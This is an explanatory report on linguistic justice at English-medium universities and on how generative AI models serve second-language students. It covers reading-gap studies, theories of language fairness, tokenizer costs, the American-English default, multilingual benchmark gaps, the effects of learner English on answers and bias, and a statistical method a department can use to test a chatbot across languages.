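# Linguistic justice and bias in generative AI at English-medium universities

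## English-medium universities, generative AI and the meaning of linguistic justice

Universities in much of the world teach in English to students who grew up speaking something else. An English-medium university teaches and examines mainly in English, whether or not English is the main language of the surrounding country. Linguists call this practice English-medium instruction (EMI). Linguists and political philosophers use "linguistic justice" to mean fairness in how people share the burdens, benefits and status that come with languages and with varieties of one language. Generative AI, software that produces text on request, can translate, explain and write English in seconds, so a university's decision to buy, permit or forbid it also affects who bears the burden of working in English.

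### What English-medium instruction is and how far it has spread

The most cited definition of English-medium instruction (EMI) comes from the applied linguist Ernesto Macaro, who in 2018 limited it to teaching academic subjects, other than English itself, in places where most people's first language is not English. That excludes the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, on the ground that nobody there made a policy decision to teach in English. Other scholars object that students in a London seminar can have as many different first languages as students in a Copenhagen one. Wingrove, Zuaro and colleagues (2025) adopted Macaro's definition to count programmes in *English-medium instruction in European higher education*, but conceded that it may understate the phenomenon. For decisions about AI, it is more useful to define EMI as the teaching of academic subjects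 in English to students for whom it is not the first language, wherever the campus is. Second-language students, who work in English but have another first language, use much the same reading lists and chatbots in Leeds as in Maastricht.

Wingrove and colleagues counted 24,043 English-taught degree programmes in Europe outside the UK and Ireland in 2023/24, up from 8,089 in 2013. Most of them (17,325) lead to a master's degree. The share of institutions offering at least one English-taught programme rose from 27% to 48% over the same period. In Spain it rose from 20% to 69%, while it fell slightly in Finland, Sweden, Denmark and Norway, which had started early.

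The British Council (2024) counted 183,262 on-campus bachelor's and master's programmes taught in English worldwide in March 2024, using the database of Studyportals, a commercial directory of degree courses. Of these, 40,786 were outside the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia, 48% more than in 2019. South Africa, Malaysia and China each had more than 2,200.

These counts are rough. Wingrove and colleagues used the same directory, yet their European total is higher than the British Council's 20,590, which includes Ireland. The directory lists courses that universities advertise to applicants abroad, so it probably misses English-taught courses meant for local students. A programme can also have twelve students or four hundred, and Wingrove and colleagues knew of no data on how many students take EMI programmes.

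English-speaking countries have a similar gap in their data. According to *Vocabulary and Processing Speed Explain Reading and Writing Disparities Between Linguistic Groups* (Mackiewicz and Trenkic, 2026), the UK had 732,285 international students in 2023–24, a quarter of the student body. Most come from countries where English is not the main language, but the national statistics agency records nationality rather than first language, so nobody knows how many second-language students there are.

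The balance between the two settings is shifting. In Studyportals' *Global Enrolment Benchmark Survey* (2026) of 437 institutions, 79% of those in the UK reported lower postgraduate enrolment for the autumn 2026 intake, up from 50% a year earlier, while institutions in continental Europe and Asia showed the opposite trend. Times Higher Education's *Europe and Asia gain as ‘big four’ lose international students* (2026) attributes the losses to visa crackdowns.

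Complaints about fairness differ between English-medium universities. In Maastricht or Milan, most people, often including the lecturer, are working in a second language, and the complaint is usually that English excludes or slows down people who could have studied in their own. Staff at the Politecnico di Milano went to court in 2012 when managers decided to teach every master's programme in English, and Italy's Constitutional Court eventually ruled against the decision. In Leeds or Melbourne, where the national language is not in danger, the complaint tends to be that second-language students sit the same exams as classmates who have spoken English since birth and are marked on the same scale.

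### What a second language cost students before AI

The most detailed measurements come from Britain. Mackiewicz and Trenkic tested 177 undergraduates in their first semester at one research-intensive university: 59 British students with English as their first language, 60 speakers of other European languages and 58 speakers of a variety of Chinese. The groups had similar scores on non-verbal reasoning and working memory, and their parents had similar levels of education. MacKiewicz's doctoral thesis, *English language and literacy development of home and international students* (2022), had already described the same three groups, so the tests predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

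| Average per student | British | European | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, in word families (a root word and its derived forms) | 16,400 | 11,400 | 7,400 |
| Silent reading speed, words a minute | 223 | 174 | 133 |
| Time to read an 8,000-word article once at that speed | 36 min | 46 min | 60 min |
| Comprehension questions attempted in 15 minutes, out of 38 | 30.8 | 25.9 | 16.8 |
| Questions answered correctly | 25.4 | 20.4 | 12.2 |
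| Share correct of those attempted | 82% | 78% | 72% |
| Points captured in a ten-minute written summary | 8.4 | 7.0 | 4.3 |

The article times are simple arithmetic on the reading speeds; the other figures are from Mackiewicz and Trenkic.

Much of the gap is due to time pressure. The Chinese students reached little more than half as many comprehension questions as the British students, but they answered 72% of the questions they reached correctly, compared with 82% for the British students. The difference in accuracy between European and British students was not statistically significant. An untimed exam would remove much of the disadvantage, though not all of it for the Chinese students.

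Mackiewicz and Trenkic then found that group membership alone accounted for 43% of the variation in comprehension scores, but added 0.1% once they had taken account of vocabulary, grammar and reading speed. Nationality predicted comprehension because it was related to English proficiency, mostly vocabulary. A university that targets support by nationality will therefore help some students who do not need it and miss others who do.

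Trenkic and Warmington (2018), in *Language and literacy skills of home and international university students*, found that about eight months at university did not close the reading gap between 63 Chinese master's students and 64 British first-year undergraduates on social science degrees. The Chinese students had all met the university's language requirement, 24 of them through a short preparatory course. On arrival, they read a passage aloud at 99 words a minute, compared with 166 for the British students. About eight months later, the figures were 96 and 177. Comprehension scores were 42% for the Chinese students and 62% for the British students on arrival, and 43% and 66% later.

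Trenkic and Warmington found that language and literacy scores on arrival explained 51% of the variation in the Chinese students' grades but did not predict the British students' grades. They infer that English limits what students can achieve until they reach a certain level, after which other things matter more. They also infer that the usual entry requirement is below that level, which should worry admissions offices. This is a correlation among 63 people at one university, and earlier schooling could have affected both their English and their grades. Still, the two groups were equally good at non-verbal reasoning, and a threshold would produce this pattern.

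The recommended IELTS score for starting a degree is 7.5 on a scale of 1 to 9, but a 2020–21 review summarised by Mackiewicz and Trenkic found only one UK institution that required it, while most accepted 6.0. They add that universities short of money have a reason to keep their requirements flexible. In their own analysis of national data for 2014–2024, 32% of students from outside Europe did not get a first or upper-second-class degree, the grades that employers and graduate schools usually ask for, compared with 22% of British students and 18% of European students. The data include no language records, so they cannot separate the effect of English from other differences between the groups. However, the European students' results show that studying in a second language does not necessarily lead to worse grades.

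*English-medium instruction and impact on academic performance* (Bälter, Kann and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of teaching language by randomly assigning 2,263 participants in Sweden to Swedish or English versions of the same online programming course. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Worse results and more drop-outs when teaching is in English*, those on the Swedish version answered 73% more test questions correctly, and those on the English version dropped out at a 25% higher rate. The two results overlap, since people who leave early answer fewer questions. An online course also lacks the classmates and lecturers who help students through a degree. Even so, this is a large effect in a country where most people speak English well. Hans Malmström, one of the researchers, cautioned that a single study is no basis for radical change in language policy, in an announcement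 by KTH, the Stockholm university that ran the trial with Chalmers.

Other research on learning in EMI is more positive, but the evidence is weaker. *Effectiveness of EMI in higher education* (Lee, Rose and colleagues, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,747 participants and found large gains between the start and end of EMI courses, of 1.57 standard deviations in subject knowledge and 0.81 in English. But students usually know more at the end of a course taught in any language, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not establish cause. Research from nine European countries where people speak English well suggests no clear effect on subject learning in either direction. The safest reading is that how much EMI harms learning depends heavily on how good the student's English already is, which also fits the British evidence.

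Participation is harder to measure. Drop-out in the Swedish trial is one measure, but the other evidence is mostly qualitative. In 2020, Sender Dovchin described international students in Australia being ridiculed for their accents and stereotyped because of their speech, and the psychological harm that followed. Such work does not establish how often this happens, but it does record that some of the disadvantage comes from how other people react, which a reading test cannot detect.

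### Accounts of linguistic justice

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs gave the best-known theory in *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011). He argues that people who share problems across borders need a shared language, and that English is the only realistic candidate. He therefore welcomes its spread, but he identifies three injustices that it creates. First, native speakers free ride on the years and money that learners spend making English a shared language. Second, the rewards of the shared language go disproportionately to native speakers, partly because of prejudice in favour of their accents. Third, speakers of other languages may come to feel that their own is worth less.

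Van Parijs proposes remedies that match his diagnosis. To spread competence in English, he proposes immersion schooling everywhere and a ban on dubbing films and television. To compensate learners, he proposes "poaching the web", meaning free use of the English-language content that native speakers put online. To protect esteem, he proposes a territorial rule under which each community may make its own language the official one in its territory.

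Critics have challenged all of these remedies. Denise Réaume replied in 2015 that undubbed films and free web pages are poor compensation and do not prepare anyone to write a grant proposal, though she was writing before software could draft one on request. Anna Stilz argued that official multilingualism would protect dignity better than one official language per territory. Immersion schooling would also favour the young over people who had already left school.

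Applying Van Parijs's principle to a university means asking whether the institution, which gains from teaching in English, offsets some of the burden this places on students. Language classes and extra exam time would count. A licence for a good AI tool might also count, if it reduces that burden.

Van Parijs also offers the main defence of EMI on grounds of justice. At a 2022 conference on teaching subjects through a second language, he listed names given to EMI teachers, including killers of the local language, sellers of lucrative services and liberators of minds, and proposed "civilisers" instead. The word refers to Aristotle's idea of citizens who argue about common affairs. A worldwide public needs a language to argue in, and lecture halls where students from many countries meet are a good place to learn it. More plainly, a student from a small language community who reads English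 can use most of the world's research, and can take a degree or a job in dozens of countries. If universities withheld English from such students in the name of fairness, the children of wealthy families would still learn it privately.

Other writers focus on power. Robert Phillipson argues in *Linguistic Imperialism* (1992) that English dominates because institutions, including English teaching, keep reproducing inequalities between it and other languages. Stephen May (2015) directly criticises Van Parijs. English may let the poor and powerless debate and organise across borders, as Van Parijs says, but May asks on whose terms and to what end. Many of the poorest countries in Africa made English or French an official language long ago with no visible economic benefit. May's deeper complaint is that Van Parijs treats English as a single thing that a person either has or lacks, when in practice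 there are many Englishes and people rank them.

In a 2015 article in the *Harvard Educational Review*, Nelson Flores and Jonathan Rosa argue that the problem often lies with the listener. They use the term "white listening subject" for a way of hearing, which both people and institutions can adopt, that finds deficiency in racialised speakers even when they use the same forms that go unremarked in white speakers. If so, teaching students more standard English will not end the discrimination. Taina Saarinen and Johanna Ennser-Kananen's study of accent-reduction courses at American universities gives the idea some support. They looked at 26 course descriptions in 2020 and noted that universities were selling "intelligibility" to students, most of whom had already passed an English test to get in.

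April Baker-Bell's *Linguistic Justice* (2020) extends the argument to people who have spoken English all their lives. It focuses on Black students in the United States whose home variety, Black Language, has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. Schools commonly tell them to keep it for home and use what Baker-Bell calls White Mainstream English for anything important. Baker-Bell regards this as anti-Black racism, even when teachers mean well, because it teaches children that their language is inferior and does not protect them from racism. Baker-Bell proposes putting Black Language and its history into the curriculum. A university rule written only for international students will therefore miss some of the people who are disadvantaged because of their language.

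For Van Parijs, the problem is learners' limited English and the uncompensated cost of improving it, whereas for Flores and Rosa it is how other people judge their English. The British measurements count against a theory that attributes the whole problem to listeners, because a listener's prejudice cannot explain a reading speed of 133 words a minute. They do not count against the claim that a marker will prefer the more familiar English in two equally good essays. Both problems can exist on the same campus, and a remedy for one can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. A tool that turns every essay into standard American prose might spare students a marker's prejudice while reinforcing the idea that only one kind of English is acceptable.

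### Language models

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, so that it can answer questions, translate a lecture, summarise an article or rewrite a paragraph. ChatGPT made such models familiar. A model composes sentences from patterns in its training rather than looking them up, so it can write fluent English on almost any subject but can also state falsehoods fluently. Much of the training text is in English, and models tend to serve some languages better than others. Students started using these tools quickly, for reasons that are clear from the British figures. Mackiewicz and Trenkic cite research from 2024 in which students whose English fell short of what their courses required reported using online translation and AI summaries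 to cope.

### Three questions for a university's decisions

A university can choose a tool or write a rule without settling Van Parijs's disagreement with Flores and Rosa. Three questions cover most of what they disagree about, and the university can apply these questions to a translation service, an essay policy or a misconduct procedure.

Linguistic justice depends partly on whether an AI tool works equally well for everyone. If a university offers AI partly to make up for the disadvantage of studying in a second language, then a tool that misreads learner English (English with the errors and phrasing typical of people still learning it), or explains chemistry worse in Vietnamese than in German, gives the least help to the students with the strongest claim to it.

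One question of linguistic justice is whether equal work is judged equally by lecturers, by language models that mark essays, and by AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Flores and Rosa wrote about human listeners, but a university can ask whether any of these would have treated the same work differently if its English had sounded like a native speaker's.

Whether students end up with equal chances to learn is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because a tool can help with a task without helping the student learn. A summary in the student's first language saves the Chinese undergraduate in the British study most of an hour per article. But reading is one of the main ways people acquire academic vocabulary, and vocabulary was the main difference between the groups. Researchers disagree about whether AI tools will narrow or widen the gap between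 students. Good marks on work done with AI cannot settle the question, because a student can hand in better essays every term and still read at 133 words a minute in the final exam.

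## Testing how well a model serves students' languages and their English

A second-language student can get worse answers from a language model than a classmate does, for two reasons. The model may work less well in the student's first language than in English, or it may respond less well to learner English than to a native speaker's. The gap between languages has shrunk fast, and in the best models it has almost vanished for widely spoken languages. Researchers have studied the gap for learner English much less, and mostly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

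### Why models do better in English

A model learns each language from examples, and most of those examples are in English. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, put English at 50–60% of the web, but at about 93% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3, 90% for Meta's Llama 2 and nearly 90% for Anthropic's Claude 2. All other languages together made up the remaining tenth or so, with far more Spanish or German than Yoruba. These models date from 2020 to 2023, so the current mix may differ.

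The next disadvantage arises before the model processes a text, when a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. The tokenizer uses a fixed vocabulary that its developers built from the letter sequences that recur most in a large body of text. Common English words get their own tokens, but words in scripts that were rare in that body of text break into fragments, sometimes smaller than a single character. *Inherited Weights* (2026) defines the resulting "premium" as the number of tokens a text takes in one language divided by the number it takes in English. At a premium of 2, the same content costs twice as much wherever the provider charges by the token, and it fills twice as much of the context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once.

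*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) gives these ratios for Hindi and Marathi, two Indian languages that share a script. Applying them to a sentence that takes 20 tokens in English gives the following counts.

| Tokenizer | English | Hindi | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20 | 96 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5 | 20 | 89 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 31 | 36 |
| Sarvam-30B | 20 | 26 | 28 |

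The ratios are averages over many translated sentences, so individual sentences will differ. Each ratio is also relative to the tokenizer's own English count, so a tokenizer that handles English badly gets a lower ratio. Still, OpenAI cut the Hindi premium by two thirds between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while doubling the size of the vocabulary. Vocabulary size is only part of the explanation, since Qwen2.5 has a larger vocabulary than DeepSeek-V3 but splits Hindi into far more tokens. The text that developers build the vocabulary from seems to matter at least as much.

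Students working in a language that takes more tokens than English can fit less text into a model's context window. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 programming exercises from English and found that Bengali took 1.56 times as many tokens on GPT-4o's tokenizer. A context window of 128,000 tokens therefore holds only as much Bengali text as would take 82,000 tokens in English. On the Qwen2.5 and Mistral tokenizers, Bengali took 4.5 times as many tokens as English. The gap is smaller for European languages. French takes 31% to 58% more tokens than English in 2026, and the regional languages of France take about double, according to *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026), which comes from a company that is developing a French tokenizer and so has an interest in the result. Text in the Ethiopic script, which Amharic and Tigrinya use, takes 7.36 times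 as many tokens as English on GPT-4o's tokenizer but 2.47 times as many on that of Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model (*The African Language Tax* (2026)).

A high token count is a quick warning sign that a model may be bad at a language, but it is not proof. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) summarises research from 2021 which found that a model's performance in a language follows that language's share of the training data, and that tokens per word roughly indicate that share. Anyone can run OpenAI's public tokenizers on a page of course material and its translation, but Anthropic and Google publish no tokenizer for Claude or Gemini.

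Some evidence also suggests that models do part of their work in something close to English. In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues tried to decode the likeliest next word at each of the dozens of layers through which Llama 2 processes text. They used short prompts in other languages, each with a single correct next word. In the middle layers, the likeliest word was often the English version of the answer, and the word in the right language overtook it only near the end. For example, the English word "flower" appeared in the middle layers when the model was translating the French word into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues suggested that the model handles abstract concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages, and did not conclude that it translates everything into English. Llama 2's training data was 90% English, so a model trained on a more balanced mix might behave differently.

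Developers then adjust the trained model with sample conversations and human ratings, and this tuning seems to widen the gap between languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared models before and after tuning on tests of grammatical ability where guessing scores 50%. The two best models scored about 99% in the languages with the most text, while every model scored between 60% and 69% in those with the least. Tuned versions did worse than untuned ones throughout, and the loss was greatest in small languages. Tuning data that is mostly in English would explain this pattern, but the comparison does not establish the cause.

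Finally, developers have done most of their testing in English, and nobody is likely to fix a weakness that nobody has measured. Anthropic included tests of multilingual performance for the first time in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model that dates only from this year. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks.)

### American English as the default

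Models also favour one variety of English over others. Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as *color* and *colour*, and tracked them through the stages of building a model.

American forms made up 73–87% of the spellings and 61–75% of the vocabulary in the six audited collections of training text. They were also more common in all 21 public datasets for tuning, where they made up 76% of the 28.9 million occurrences of one form or the other. Their share rose to 81% in the data used to teach a model which answers people prefer or consider safe.

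Tokenizers showed a smaller bias towards American English. On most of the nine that Nayeem and Rafiei tested, British spellings took 3–5% more tokens than American ones, and British vocabulary took 13–19% more. An Italian tokenizer slightly favoured British spellings. Buying from a local supplier does not guarantee a model suited to local English. StableLM-2, from a British developer, splits the test words exactly as GPT-4 does because the developer reused the American model's token vocabulary.

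Nayeem and Rafiei then wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form and kept those with equal numbers of tokens. They tested an untuned and a tuned version of five models. All ten versions gave the British sentence a lower probability, and for each model the gap was wider in the tuned version.

In the last stage, which tested output, ten models wrote 50-word answers to general questions, and a classifier labelled each answer American or British. With no instruction about variety, 66–79% of the answers were labelled American. When the prompt asked for British English, the American share fell to 42–51% on encyclopaedic questions and 30–42% on conversational ones for the seven larger models, but changed by only 3 to 8 points for the three smallest. These figures somewhat overstate how often the models kept using American English, because the classifier's published error rates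 imply that it labels about one in ten British texts as American. The models are also old by now. The leading ones in the test were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

For a university in Britain, India or Nigeria, the direct effect is a spelling nuisance, and a standing instruction in the university's own chatbot removes much of it. The result is more worrying for other varieties. Models still favour the default over British English, even though British English has dictionaries, style guides and plenty of published text. Nigerian and Singaporean English have much less of this support. A student who asks a chatbot to "correct my English" may see an acceptable local phrase removed as if it were a learner's mistake, the kind of judgement that Flores and Rosa objected to in human listeners.

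### How large the gap between languages is now

On the standard tests, the best current models do almost as well in widely spoken languages as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for software developers, gives scores on Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects in 42 languages. Each figure below is the percentage by which a model's score falls short of its own English score. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most capable of the four models, and Claude Haiku 5.5 is the smallest.

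| Language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Arabic | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Hindi | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Bengali | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Swahili | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| Yoruba | 1.5 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 13.0 |

A student asking in Chinese loses under half a percent of the model's accuracy with Fable 5.2 and a little over 2% with Haiku 5.5, while a student asking in Yoruba loses 1.5% and 13%. So the choice of model matters more than the choice of language for everyone in the table, and most for speakers of the smallest languages. Anthropic ran every model at its highest effort setting, which a student on an ordinary plan may not have. It also left out up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score because a safety filter blocked them or the model did not answer,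 a share larger than most of the gaps in the Fable column. For large languages, this test can probably no longer detect a difference.

Results have changed a lot since 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) included a set of easy science questions in five African languages. GPT-4o answered 94.8% correctly in English, 86.5% in Swahili, 71.4% in Amharic and 65.8% in Yoruba. GPT-4, its predecessor, scored 89.7% in English but only 31.7% in Yoruba, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The cheaper GPT-4o mini scored 93.9% in English and 43.8% in Yoruba, so using a smaller model already meant much lower accuracy in Yoruba.

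In independent tests from 2026, the best commercial models scored well in languages with little training text, and open-weight models did worse. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for the languages of Southeast Asia, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 on mathematics in English and 96.4 in the small languages. Its science scores were 86.5 and 86.1. Open-weight models' scores fell steeply. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to 14 models in nine languages. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu, the commercial models averaged between 79% and 84%, while no open-weight or specialised medical model averaged more than 60%. Qwen3-32B, the best of the open-weight and medical models overall, scored 21.7 points lower in those three languages than in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese. *MGAL* (2026), which tested models on long documents, found that large open-weight models kept up with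 commercial ones in languages with plenty of training text but trailed them in languages with little.

Many universities would like to run an open-weight model on their own servers, for privacy or cost. They may lose little quality by doing so in English, Spanish or Chinese, but a university with many students from East Africa would lose a lot. The gap seems to be closing here too. In *M-GATE* (2026), average translation scores for small languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive model releases, compared with 0.82 to 0.85 for large ones.

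Multiple-choice tests probably understate the difference between languages in real use. The model only has to pick an answer, so its score doesn't drop if it would explain that answer clumsily or confusingly in Yoruba. Small differences in accuracy also add up when a task has many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time in English and 97% of the time in another language, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake 82% of the time in English and 54% in the other language.

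Results for agents, models that carry out tasks by using websites and other software, fit that arithmetic. In one set of results in *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi 2.6 scored 51.7 in English and about 37 in Spanish, German and French. A multiple-choice test would show hardly any gap between English and these languages. *LoWAgent* (2026) tested agents in browsers and also found lower scores outside English, though commercial models, including GPT-6, lost less than open-weight ones. A student working in German might notice the difference when an agent searches a library catalogue and drafts a reading list, but probably not when a chatbot answers a single question about photosynthesis.

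### Questions in learner English

Many second-language students will write to a chatbot in English anyway, because their course, readings and assignments are in English. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) reports the largest test so far of how much this disadvantages them. The study used real requests for writing help from two public collections of chatbot conversations. A model translated the Chinese requests into English at set levels from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) on five scales that teachers use for learners' essays: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). At the lowest level, one request for a letter begins, "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate".

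The resulting dataset, FABLE, holds 190,911 versions. Zhou and colleagues gave the same 5,000 of them to 34 open-weight models. Another model, which also saw a good translation of the original request, graded each answer from 1 to 5. Each extra point on a scale of prompt quality was associated with an answer scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored only about 0.21 points higher.

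The losses also add up. Zhou and colleagues' main calculation covers four of the scales, leaving out organisation because it overlapped too much with the others. By their figures, a prompt one point worse on all four would lose between a quarter and half a point, more than a tenfold larger model would gain. Content and mechanics mattered more than vocabulary and grammar. In a second analysis, which compared pairs of requests with nearly the same meaning on three other models, better mechanics still went with better answers, but better grammar went with slightly worse ones. It is therefore worth taking a moment to correct a question's spelling and punctuation before sending it, but polishing its grammar probably helps little.

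The models did not copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but they tended to mirror a request's thin ideas, weak organisation or narrow vocabulary. This could matter a good deal for someone who turns to a chatbot because their vocabulary is narrow. However, Zhou and colleagues tested mirroring on only three models, all with 20 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards.

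These results may not fully carry over to a campus. A model produced the learner English by following instructions, and every request started in Chinese, so a French or Arabic speaker's errors might have different effects. The tasks all involved writing, such as drafting, editing and summarising, and included no physics problems or questions about a lecture. Zhou and colleagues looked only at first replies, which is reasonable because a poor one leaves the student with the extra work of repairing it. But students do ask again, and some of the gap must close when they do.

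The grading is a weaker point. The grading model's scores correlated moderately (0.55) with those of two human graders on 100 answers, and the grader was itself one of the 34 models under test. In the study, "content" means how relevant and developed the ideas in a request are, and a human tutor would also give a vaguer answer to a vaguer request. Human checkers gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, so some of the lost quality may reflect lost information. The student gets a worse answer either way, but the cause affects the remedy. Helping students to say more in a request would recover the quality lost through missing information, whereas a model that tolerates errors better would not.

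Errors can also change what a model assumes about people. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) added common learner errors in articles, prepositions, verbs and spelling to three standard tests of bias written in correct English. In one test, the model has to identify whom a pronoun refers to. Given "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him", one model correctly identified "him" as the housekeeper ten times out of ten. With errors in the sentence, it chose the carpenter eight times out of ten and explained that housekeepers are typically female. When the pronoun was "her", the errors did not make its answers worse.

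That example used errors in 30% of the words, whereas real learner writing usually has errors in 10–20%. The gap between the models' accuracy on sentences that fit a gender stereotype and on those that contradict it widened by 1 to 3 points at 10% and by 3 to 4 points at 20%. Preposition errors had the largest effect, probably because a wrong preposition is more likely than a missing article to change the meaning. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that when errors obscure a sentence, the model relies on the familiar association. Errors in the text the model was asked about had this effect, while errors in the instructions mostly did not. A student who pastes in their own error-filled draft about nurses and surgeons therefore runs a greater risk of a stereotyped answer than one who only phrases the request badly.

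Results for race and religion were weaker and less consistent than those for gender. The errors were artificial, and the five models were open-weight and modest in size, so the figures may not hold for current commercial models. When Marcuzzi and colleagues gave one model extra training on text with errors, the additional bias disappeared on one test and shrank on another, so developers could reduce the problem this way.

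Lifelong speakers of less prestigious varieties of English face a related problem that does not come from making mistakes. Marcuzzi and colleagues summarise the main findings. In 2024, Eve Fleisig and colleagues found that ChatGPT's replies to minority varieties of English were more stereotyping and demeaning than its replies to standard ones. The same year, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed that models made harsher judgements about employability and criminality when the text was in African American English, which Baker-Bell calls Black Language, while avoiding open racism. In 2025, Manon Reusens and colleagues reported that accuracy on some tasks depended on whether the writer was a native speaker, and that telling the model whether the writer was one changed its answers, even when the information was false. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies, but there is no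 good reason to assume that the problem has disappeared.

Telling a model about a student's background can change its answers. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added simulated conversations to health and safety questions, varying the user's first language, education, insurance status and manner. Models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral families then got some questions wrong that they had previously got right. Because the design mixes these cues together, it cannot show how much of the change was due to language. It does suggest that students are safer writing "explain this in short sentences" than "I am not a native speaker".

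Some of the ways a model adjusts to its user are welcome, and a university needs a way to identify them. In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) give the example of the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests that the answer is brown, whereas "colour" suggests black and white. They consider this kind of adjustment good for the user, but consider it unethical to give students from different social backgrounds answers of different educational value. On this view, a chatbot may use simpler words for a student with limited English but should not teach that student simpler chemistry.

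### Which language to ask in

Leading models answer questions in Spanish, Chinese, Arabic or Hindi almost as well as questions in English, but a vague question may get a much worse answer. Students who speak one of these as a first language and have access to a leading model are therefore better off asking in whichever language lets them put the question more fully and precisely. Often this will be their first language, especially when they are still working out what confuses them. The reply can still help them prepare for an exam in English if they ask for the English term beside each concept. Anthropic advises naming the language of the reply explicitly and writing in a language's own script instead of transliterating it into Latin letters.

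English is safer for speakers of small languages, particularly on a free or open-weight model, and for long tasks with many steps. It also makes sense to paste in an English reading untranslated and ask for the explanation in another language, since translating the reading first can introduce errors and usually uses more tokens. When the answer matters, a student can ask in both languages. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong.

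This advice combines ratings of answer quality from 1 to 5 with percentages of correct answers, which do not convert into each other. A university can do better by testing the model it intends to provide, on its own courses and in its students' languages.

### A campus test

A department should follow the design of *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), which changed only the language and kept the content, question, reference answer and model the same. It might take 100 questions with agreed answers from past exams and have someone who knows the subject and the students' language translate them. It should put each version to the model in a fresh conversation, using the plan and settings that students will have. Markers should not know which language an answer was written in, so someone may need to translate the replies before marking.

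Suppose the model gets 88 questions right in English and 79 in language X. The two totals are not enough to judge the gap. The department also needs to know how the results pair up, question by question:

| | Right in X | Wrong in X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 74 | 14 | 88 |
| Wrong in English | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

On 81 of the questions, the model was right in both languages or wrong in both, so the test uses only the other 19. It got 14 of these right only in English and 5 right only in X. If language had no effect, each of the 19 would be equally likely to favour English or X, and the chance of 5 or fewer favouring X would be 16,664 divided by 524,288, or about 0.032. A gap in the other direction would have been equally interesting, so the department doubles this to get a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. This is the exact McNemar test, which any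 spreadsheet can do.

The result falls just short of the usual 0.05 threshold, but reporting that the model works equally well in both languages would be a mistake. The best estimate is still a gap of nine points, and the data are compatible with a gap of almost nothing to about 17 points. The test was too small. With 200 questions and the same proportions, 28 against 10, the p-value would be about 0.005. If the true gap is nine points and the pattern of disagreement is the same, a test of 200 questions would detect it about four times in five.

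The department should fix the larger number of questions in advance and, ideally, use new ones. Adding ten at a time until the p-value drops below 0.05 will eventually produce a statistically significant gap between any two languages, even if the model handles both equally well. A test of this size can also miss small gaps. If the model answered 4% of questions correctly only in English and 2% correctly only in X, reliably detecting that two-point gap would take more than a thousand questions. A university that licenses one of the strongest models will therefore probably find no gap for Spanish or Chinese, and would do better to test smaller languages and cheaper models.

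Testing several languages also makes false findings more likely. With ten languages and a threshold of 0.05 for each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a gap by luck alone. The simple correction, which Jin and colleagues also use, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.005 for each of ten languages. Explanations that markers rate from 1 to 5 can't be counted as right or wrong, so Jin and colleagues describe another test for them. The evaluator takes the difference between the two ratings for each question, flips the signs of these differences at random at least a thousand times, and checks how often chance alone produces an average difference as large as the observed one.

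Someone who speaks language X should then read the 14 questions that the model got right only in English. If a translated question is ambiguous, the translation caused the gap. If the model used the wrong technical term throughout, adding a short glossary to the chatbot's standing instructions may fix most of the errors. If the model got the subject itself wrong, students who speak X should be told that English is the safer language to use with the chatbot for that course.

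The same method works for learner English, and the department can avoid the artificial prompts that limit the published studies. With permission, it can collect questions as second-language students typed them, have a tutor rewrite each one in fluent English without adding information, and compare the model's answers to the two versions. It should use human markers, because the automatic grader in the FABLE study agreed only loosely with people. The department should repeat the test when the supplier replaces the model, since a result for Haiku 5.5 is weak evidence about its replacement.

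## Translating readings and lectures

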